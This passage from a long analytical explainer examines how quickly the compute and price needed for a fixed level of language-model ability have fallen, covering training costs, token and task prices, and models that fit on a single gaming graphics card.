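Between 2019 and 2024, changes in both chips and software cut the cost of training 64-fold. If hardware price-performance kept doubling every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, hardware contributed a factor of 5.7, or 42% of the fall on a log scale. On the same assumption, it contributed a factor of 6.6, or 28%, over the whole seven years to 2026. Its share would have been 36% if the price of an operation had continued to halve every two years until 2026. Depending on which of these two seven-year figures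 is used, everything else contributed a factor of 80 to 140, enough to halve the cost every 12 or 13 months.

"Everything else" is broader than algorithms, since it includes getting more work out of the same chips. It also depends on how the chips are rented. Karpathy notes that renting spare capacity, which the owner can take back at short notice, lowers the cost to about $15. Comparing that with the ordinary 2019 price would exaggerate the progress.

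Some of the gain came from three changes in 2026, which cut the record time from 3.04 hours to 2.02 in five weeks. One used 8-bit numbers and a deeper model, trained for slightly less than the ideal time. Another processed more text between updates to the model's parameters. Together these saved 17 minutes. Contributors then switched the training text to ClimbMix, a collection from the chip maker Nvidia, and saved another 44 minutes, which is 76% of the improvement on a log scale. A little of that saving came from finishing closer to GPT-2's score, which the previous record beat by 0.0037 and the new one by only 0.0006.

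### A halving every eight months

While GPT-2 is a single example at one level of performance, Ho and colleagues estimated a longer trend from over 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They compared the models by *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. They fitted the same kind of formula as Erdil and Besiroglu and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

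Their often-quoted 22,000-fold gain follows from this pace, since it amounts to 14.4 halvings, which take 9.6 years at 8 months each. Some later papers attach the figure to the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which would imply a slower pace. The figure is in the middle of a very wide range. Over the same 9.6 years, a halving every 14 months gives only about a 300-fold gain, and one every 5 months gives almost 9 million-fold.

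The middle of the published interval may also be too high. Developers probably use the most compute on the methods that already work best, so large amounts of compute and good methods tend to appear together in the published record. A formula fitted to that record can attribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, cites a 2025 note in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this bias may cut the estimated progress about tenfold. That would leave roughly 2,200-fold, or a halving every 10 months, which is still inside the published interval. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise warns that relaxing some usual assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

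### Taking a modern model apart

A trend line doesn't show which inventions saved the compute, so Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent. They measured how many times as much compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. This factor is the newer part's *compute-equivalent gain*.

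| Newer part | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Rescales values before a block of the network uses them, not afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Adjusts each parameter at its own pace during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Gives the network each token's position in a form it can use more easily | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Replaces a simpler mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17 |
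| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how fast the parameters move as training goes on | under 1.05 |

These gains are modest, and they don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues put back the old normalization, position encoding, inner function and schedule all at once. Based on the separate tests, the model should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much.

They then compared the modern Transformer with an *LSTM*, a kind of network that many language models used before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separate gains together gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute for the Transformer, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

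This is probably because engineers adapt the parts of a model to each other, so an old part does more harm in a new model than it did in its original one. Wu's six factors for KataGo may overstate their joint effect for the same reason. The combined figures also depend on the method of measurement. They are 7.9 and 1.33 when read off fitted curves, but 5.9 and 2.7 when read off individual training runs.

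Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at this scale, even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

### Gains that grow with compute

The 7.9-fold saving applies to very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues suspected that it would be larger for bigger ones. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute C:

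loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest, the avoidable loss, shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss and 14% of the LSTM's.

The LSTM needs much more compute to make up for that small difference. It needs 7.9 times as much as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the factor is about 77, reasonably close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change. The Transformer is therefore a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used. The later refinements hardly changed the slope, since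 the Transformer's exponent was still 0.089 with the four old parts put back.

A second scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to put most of it into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, a rule known as "Chinchilla" scaling. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, formulas used by Gundlach and colleagues give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text under the 2020 advice, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the 2022 rule.

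By the same formulas, the change cuts training compute by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. The smaller model also takes about an eighth as much compute to run, a saving that estimates of training compute leave out. It isn't clear how many developers followed either rule, so these figures compare two recommendations and may not describe actual savings.

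To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for that year's budgets:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the 2020 advice to the 2022 advice | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

"Everything else" combines the measured factor of 1.33 with a factor of 2 from other papers for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale.

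At a small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the period may be only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years, assuming its efficiency doubles every two years. Hardware's share of the combined gain, measured in logarithms, would then be 54%, compared with about a quarter under the 22,000-fold estimate.

Still, the figure of 20 excludes gains from better training text and better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates for both and get a total of about 76-fold for small models. With that total, algorithms again account for slightly more than hardware, whose share is 44%.

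### Choosing the baseline

When some gains depend on scale, the measured pace of progress depends on the old method used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, always using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design and adding no new techniques. Each model gets 4.1 times as much compute as the last, which is about how fast training compute for notable models has grown.

These models all share the same design, and their compute grows 4.1-fold a year. An ordinary Transformer would need twice as much compute to match any of them, from the first to the last, so the design shows no progress relative to the Transformer. An LSTM's compute would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep up, so the same design appears to improve by 63% a year when the LSTM is the baseline.

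The 63% measures how quickly someone who stuck with LSTMs would fall behind the frontier, not how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls. For a given loss, replacing an LSTM with a Transformer saves compute once (29-fold at a loss of 4.4), and that saving doesn't grow as frontier budgets do. So neither the 3,360-fold total nor the Transformer's 352-fold share measures how much less compute an old, modest skill now requires.

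GPT-2, for example, was already a Transformer, so the switch to that design, the largest single gain in the table, did nothing to make it cheaper to match. The 2022 advice on budgets didn't help much either, since it gives a gain of only about 1.1-fold at the 4 × 10¹⁹ operations that Karpathy gives for a nanochat run. The savings of the past seven years must have come from elsewhere, such as better text, better use of the chips and many smaller improvements.

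### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the standard estimate. The 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times as large, so applying the curves to it assumes that they hold across that whole range.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, where they had measurements. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they didn't fix the curves at that point, it ranged from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold, but that test is too harsh because it also changes the predictions in the range where they had data. The first version of the paper gave the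 total as 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

These ranges are too wide to rule out Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust, because it held for every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

Their LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very few have done the same for LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. At one size, switching off dropout, which ignores random parts of the network during training, cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A better way to scale LSTMs would shrink the gap between the slopes.

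Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Several earlier studies found that changing a network's design barely affects them, but a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

The experiments also used the same training text throughout, so they could not measure the contribution of better text. Better text might explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

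### Better text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss depends on the text, so they couldn't use it to compare the models. Instead, they tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, most of them multiple-choice.

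The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the training text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo-2, an open model, and the training text was UltraFineWeb. UltraFineWeb's makers started with a much larger web crawl and used a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these factors would give a 44-fold reduction, with data accounting for 66% of it on a log scale. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a reduction of only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall.

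The order matters again. Assuming both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, data contributes 12-fold if it changes first and about 4-fold if it changes second. Its log share is 92% if first and 52% if second, for an average of 72%. Data contributes the larger share either way, but the margin is uncertain. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects on scores can add up this way even if the savings in compute don't multiply.

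The choice of test probably favours improvements in data. The classifiers that filter modern training text select material that helps models do well, which may mean doing well on questions like these. The Pile, which predates these filtered collections, did worse than OpenWebText even though it is newer than OpenWebText and has more legal opinions, patents, scientific papers and code. Patel and Han think that this variety did little to raise its score because the test consists mostly of questions in ordinary English.

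The results also may not hold for larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may gain more from extra text of lower quality than from repeated passes over a small, carefully chosen collection. Filtering could therefore matter less for frontier models. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design were valuable because they kept the training of very large models from becoming unstable or impossibly slow. A test that stops at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure that benefit. Gundlach and colleagues point to a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which one new collection gave a 10-fold gain in efficiency, but most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency.

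These reservations matter less when estimating the cost of matching an old model, because such a model is usually small by current standards. New text produced most of the 2026 saving in Karpathy's records, which is consistent with Patel and Han's experiment. The joint gain of about 15-fold is still smaller than the 80- to 140-fold fall in GPT-2's retraining cost after excluding changes in hardware prices. Much of the difference presumably comes from engineering that a count of operations doesn't capture and from changes made after 2025.

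Better text may not keep making training cheaper. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can only filter a fixed stock so far. Model-written text might extend that stock, but the experiment didn't cover it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which had argued for the importance of data a year earlier, also reported signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more than in 2022–2024. Its examples include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks that a program can score, and Muon, a new method for adjusting parameters. Nanochat also uses Muon.

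### Estimates of faster progress

Some recent estimates are much higher than all of these. They measure *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a level falls after a model first reaches it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, reports a faster pace than Ho and colleagues did. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, estimates that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months.

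| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes and text together | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| GPT-2 retraining, without hardware prices | 2019–2026 | about 2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| MIRI's team | recent models | 16- to 60-fold |

The GPT-2 row is in dollars at constant hardware prices, so it includes gains from better use of the chips. Patel and Han report a more recent estimate by Ho of threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which contains the figures in every row.

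The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues used loss, whereas catch-up studies use tests of ability, and developers now improve test scores in ways that don't show up in loss. They add reinforcement learning after the main training, and they may tune a small model to a particular test or train it on a larger model's answers. In that last case, the small model's compute figure doesn't include the compute used for the larger one.

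Unusual models also have more influence on catch-up estimates, because these estimates depend on the cheapest model at each date. Mertens and colleagues measured a 50-fold fall when small developers were excluded and an 8,000-fold fall when they were included. If each fall took the whole period of the data, the yearly rates were about 5-fold and 40-fold. The second rate is as high as those in the bottom row of the table.

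Agreement between estimates can be just as misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures. Two are for training: Ho and colleagues' halving every 8 months, and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The third, the threefold a year that *The Price of Progress* found after allowing for hardware prices, is for running a finished model.

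The highest rates can't have applied to GPT-2's level for long. A fall of 16-fold a year for seven years would be about 270 million-fold, but the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 900-fold, even with cheaper hardware included. The cost also fell unevenly. Until 2024, few people had a reason to train such an old model cheaply, and the cost fell by about 2.3-fold a year. It then fell 14-fold in less than two years, as Karpathy and others began to compete on training time, as teams had earlier competed on price in DAWNBench.

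## The price of renting a language model of fixed ability

Most people who use language models never train one. They pay a company to run a finished model on its own machines. The company quotes prices per million tokens and usually charges more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Many companies also give a discount on *cached* input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, calculates the cost of a task from these three prices:

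cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer counts as output, so the user pays for it too.

### From tokens to tasks

Suppose a model charges $10 per million output tokens and writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem. Ignoring input, the solution costs one cent. A year later, a new model charges $1 per million tokens but reasons for longer and writes 5,000 tokens. The token price has fallen tenfold, but the solution costs half a cent, so its price has only halved. If the new model had written 20,000 tokens, the solution would have cost two cents, twice the original price.

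The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and an index of token prices would have shown a rise even though the same score had become cheaper.

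The cost of a task also depends on its mix of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examines programs that use a language model to fix software over many steps. At a low reasoning setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. Studies of token prices usually assume a fixed mix, most often three input tokens for each output token, which is unlike the mix in this kind of work or in a long mathematical proof.

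### Epoch AI's study of token prices

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast token prices had fallen at fixed scores on six tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and conversation. Each time a new model set a record on a test, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, the researchers listed each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. They left out reasoning models, because a price per token makes them look cheaper than they are.

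Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the performance threshold, with a median of 50. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The two prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is 40-fold a year because it uses a fitted line that starts above the first price and ends below the last.

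The highest rates are based on very little data. In Epoch AI's published price data, the 900-fold annual rate is for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It comes from a line fitted to four models, the fewest the study allowed. These models were released within seven months of each other, and the price fell about 60-fold in that time. The 900-fold figure extrapolates that pace to a full year.

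The trends also overlap, since nine of the 21 in the published data end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi-4, at $0.12. If Phi-4 does better on such tests than in ordinary use, all nine rates are too high. Epoch AI warned that developers may tune models to well-known tests, and that this seemed to have become more common since 2024. Prices also fell fastest in that period, and the median rate rises from 50-fold to 200-fold when only data from January 2024 onward are included.

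### The price of a whole test

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and three colleagues, tracks the cost of running an entire test, which takes account of longer reasoning. The researchers recovered old token prices from archived copies of a price-comparison site, Artificial Analysis, for April 2024 to November 2025. They took the cheapest seller of each model and multiplied its prices by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the equation

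log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near the top, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The term with b accounts for the higher price of better models. The coefficient c then gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. If c is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

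The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |
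| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

The paper's headline figure, a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year, comes from the first column. The software figure is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

These rates are far below Epoch AI's median of 50-fold a year. Gundlach and his colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that they counted tokens, studied a later period and included more models. Token counts probably explain only part of it, because when Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of whole tests, the costs had fallen at similar rates. The largest gap was 200-fold against 400-fold a year.

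### Margins, hardware and algorithms

The first step in separating the causes is to limit the effect of sellers' margins by looking only at *open-weight models*. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these models, so a host that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models, compared with 5.3-fold for all models. The researchers attribute such differences largely to competition.

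The second step removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The researchers assume that the cost of computing falls 30% a year, so they multiply 4.6 by 0.7 to get 3.2. They attribute the remaining fall in price to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. On a log scale, algorithms account for 70% of the total fall on GPQA Diamond, hardware for 21% and margins for 9%.

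The same steps give a different split for the mathematics test, with algorithms at 48%, hardware at 15% and margins at 37%. But a seller charges the same token price whether a customer asks about chemistry or algebra, so shrinking margins alone should not cut the price 2.5-fold a year on one test and less than 1.2-fold on the other. Some of the gap may reflect faster progress in mathematics by proprietary models. Much of it could be chance, since the intervals are wide.

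The method works only if hosts' margins stay about the same, though hosts don't have to sell exactly at cost. If they charged 60% above cost at the start of a year and 10% above cost at the end, prices would fall 1.45-fold without any technical progress, and the algorithms' part on GPQA Diamond would drop from 3.2-fold to 2.2-fold. If hosts instead began by selling at a loss to win customers and later raised their prices towards cost, the true technical gain would be larger than 3.2-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 study found no clear evidence that margins explained the price drops.

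The hardware step has a small arithmetical problem, because a rise of about 30% a year in performance per dollar, the figure its source reports, cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by 23%, not 30%. Dividing by 1.3 leaves a 3.5-fold fall due to algorithms on GPQA Diamond and a 3.6-fold fall on the mathematics test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats the mismatch. It quotes 3.22-fold for algorithms and about 1.3-fold for hardware, which multiply to 4.2, while the measured fall was 4.6-fold.

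Using a single hardware trend is also a simplification. Hosts use different chips, and the speed of a large model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Chips that can work with numbers of fewer bits add to the gain, and that part is as hard to divide between hardware and software here as it was in DAWNBench. If the hardware that hosts use had become twice as cost-effective each year, only a 2.3-fold gain would be left to attribute to algorithms.

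The estimate depends most on which models are included. When all open-weight models are counted, rather than only those on the frontier of price and score, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, this becomes 0.85-fold, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and his colleagues think that many developers were improving other things, such as speed or skills that these tests don't cover. That explanation is reasonable, but "about 3 times a year" still describes only the best open-weight models at each price, not the typical one.

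### Why the rate depends on the score

The researchers also divided the GPQA Diamond results into bands by score and tracked the price of the cheapest models in each. The price fell about 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so the pooled rate of 5.3 is a poor guide to either. At those rates, a job that costs $1 today would cost 3 cents next year if it needs a model in the highest band and 59 cents if it needs one in the lowest.

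Part of the explanation may be technical. Mixture-of-experts models offered some of the best prices at high scores, but ordinary models remained cheaper at the lowest scores. Gundlach and his colleagues suggest that each "expert" inside such a model has to be large enough to be useful, so a small model gains nothing from being divided. Distillation may also help more at high scores, because there is little left to save on a model that already costs a few cents per million tokens.

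Prices also seem to fall fastest when a level of ability is new. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, examined the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, costs fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a level, but by 32% a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. One explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

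If so, a high score band and a low one may partly show the same process at different stages. In late 2025, models had only recently reached the highest scores but had reached the lowest long before. The 31-fold rate would then slow as the highest scores became common, and a forecast that extended it for several years would be much too optimistic.

Emberson and Roodman find that, overall, the price of a given level of ability falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 per question in early 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later, a 725-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year.

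Prices fall more slowly when tracked by class of model rather than at a fixed ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is a fall of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year respectively. Economy models also become more able each year, and these rates don't count that improvement.

### Zhu's price index

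Statistical agencies face a similar problem with computers, which improve while their prices stay roughly the same. One of their methods is a *hedonic index*, which uses regression to estimate how the price of constant quality changes each month. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute built one for language models in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), using 21,024 posted prices and a single scale of ability that he estimated from 4,605 test scores.

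From January 2025 to July 2026, his main index of price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

Zhu's rate is low partly because his index covers the whole market, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest models. Yet even the lowest price for a model with at least the median ability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year. For ability in the top quarter at that date, it fell 2.3-fold a year. The price again fell faster for the higher level of ability, but both rates are far below 31-fold.

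Tuning models to tests could affect all of these estimates. Zhu flagged six widely used tests on which newer models did suspiciously well for their general ability, possibly because the questions had leaked into their training data. Removing those tests hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the estimated distances between them. As a result, the estimated yearly fall shrank from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold, or from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold with another way of handling measurement error.

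For the price of a completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The result changes direction with the method and the starting month:

| Months covered | Length of regression window | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | All months pooled | 36% rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 7 months | 120% rise |
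| March 2026 to July 2026 | 13 months | 38% fall |

None of the three differs reliably from zero. Zhu has withdrawn the result for completed tasks that the first version of the paper reported. His token counts all date from July or August 2026, and he had to apply them to every earlier month, so the index can't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. It also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. The index therefore neither contradicts nor confirms their 13-fold rate.

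### How long high costs last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that long reasoning adds a lasting cost to using AI. Reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay for the extra output every time the model is used.

In its reply, Epoch AI agrees about the initial cost but doubts that it lasts. Smaller models come to match larger ones, better software makes each token cheaper to produce, and developers train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI estimates "very roughly" that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If a complex job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the same job would cost $2,000 two years later at the slower rate and $500 at the faster one.

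The FrontierMath example fits this range, since a threefold fall in eight months is about 5-fold a year. But it is a single case, and a trend measured at a low score on one test may not hold for long practical jobs. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will never handle such jobs well, however much they learn from larger ones. It also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle in use than their test scores suggest.

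Ord's argument is stronger for users who always want the best model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record required a larger model or longer reasoning. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant.

Customers also have to switch models to get most of the savings. Zhu found that the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year.

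## Language models on one gaming graphics card

People who run an open-weight model at home pay no per-token price, but the model has to fit in their machine's memory. The lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI reported for a single gaming card comes from a 2025 study of open-weight models small enough to fit on Nvidia's RTX 4090 (24 GB of memory) or its successor, the RTX 5090 (32 GB).

| Measure | What it scores | Average lag |
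|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | An average over several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Elo ratings from people's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags aren't independent findings, because the Intelligence Index included the other two tests.

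### How Epoch AI measured the lag

For each measure, Epoch AI selected two groups of models: those that had the best score of any model when they were released, and those that had the best score of any open-weight model that fit the card. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the two lines as the lag. Percentage scores can't go above 100%, so a straight line can't describe them for long, but a curve that levels off gave nearly the same lags. Epoch AI also refitted the lines to 500 random resamplings of the models. The resulting intervals are for the slopes of the lines, not the lags.

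Single pairs of models from the same data vary more than the averages suggest. On GPQA Diamond:

| First frontier model at the level | First model on one card | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, 35%, July 2023 | Gemma 2 27B, 36%, June 2024 | 11 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 54%, June 2024 | Phi-4, 57.5%, December 2024 | 6 months |
| o1, 75%, December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74%, July 2025 | 7 months |

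(The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.) The last pair fell one percentage point short of a match, which is only about two of the test's 198 questions.

Specialists with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to take the test in 2024 scored about 70%. In Epoch AI's data, o1 was the first model above that score, and EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, was the first model above it that fits on one card. The lag at expert level was therefore about seven months, compared with a little over two years in Go and about nine years in chess. EXAONE 4.0 needs the 32 GB card. The best model in the data that fits on the 24 GB card, Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, reached 68.9% in April 2025.

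### What fits in 24 or 32 GB

A model on a graphics card needs memory for three things. Its parameters take about 0.54 bytes each in the compressed form that home users usually run. The model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid recalculating them. This *KV cache* grows with the length of the text, and Epoch AI allowed about 7.1 GB for 8,000 tokens. The software that runs the model takes about another 2.1 GB.

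| | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache and software | 9.2 GB | 9.2 GB |
| Left for parameters | 14.8 GB | 22.8 GB |
| Largest model, at 0.54 bytes per parameter | 27 billion parameters | 42 billion parameters |

Epoch AI rounds the second limit to 40 billion. The newer card has only a third more memory, but the limit rose by about half because the other 9.2 GB stayed the same.

A 1.5-fold larger limit explains very little of the progress. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the model would fill about 40 cards with 24 GB each. Google's Gemma 2 27B, with 1/67 as many parameters, overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena a year later, scoring 1,286 to GPT-4's 1,275.

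Models of the same size also improved. Gemma 2 27B scored 36% on GPQA Diamond in June 2024, and Gemma 3 27B scored 43% in March 2025. By April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had scored 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). All three fit on the RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022, so here too the hardware was available before the models.

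### Quantization

Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 GB of memory, more than either card has. *Quantization* stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually four, which can represent only 16 different values.

A typical method divides the parameters into small blocks and stores one scale for each block. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.35 and the program stores whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.35 ÷ 7 = 0.05. A parameter of 0.12 is 2.4 times the scale, so the program stores a 2 and later reads it back as 0.10. The scales also take some space, so the average is 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of half a byte.

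The model's parameters shrink from 54 GB to 14.6 GB, a 3.7-fold reduction. The model also runs faster, because the card has to read every parameter that the model uses to produce each token, and there are now fewer bytes to read. At 14.6 GB, a card that reads a trillion bytes a second, about what an RTX 4090 does, can produce at most 68 tokens a second.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits introduces rounding error. Small errors usually do little harm, but the harm grows as the number of bits falls. In November 2026 the company PrismML compressed Qwen3.8 27B, a later Alibaba model, to 5.9 GB, or about 1.75 bits per parameter. The compressed model still scored below the original on tests of long computer tasks, though by less than PrismML's previous version, as reported in HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される*.

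Epoch AI's study does not correct its lags for rounding error. Its memory calculation assumes 4-bit parameters, but most of the test scores come from organisations that probably ran the models at higher precision. A home user's copy may therefore do slightly worse than its published score.

A 27-billion-parameter model fits on the card only because it is quantized. But quantization doesn't explain why such models kept improving, because Epoch AI assumed 4-bit storage throughout its data.

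### Distillation

Distillation is a better candidate. A developer gives a large model many questions, collects its reasoning and answers, and trains a small model to predict them token by token. The small model learns from worked solutions that it could not have produced, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the trial and error that taught the large model.

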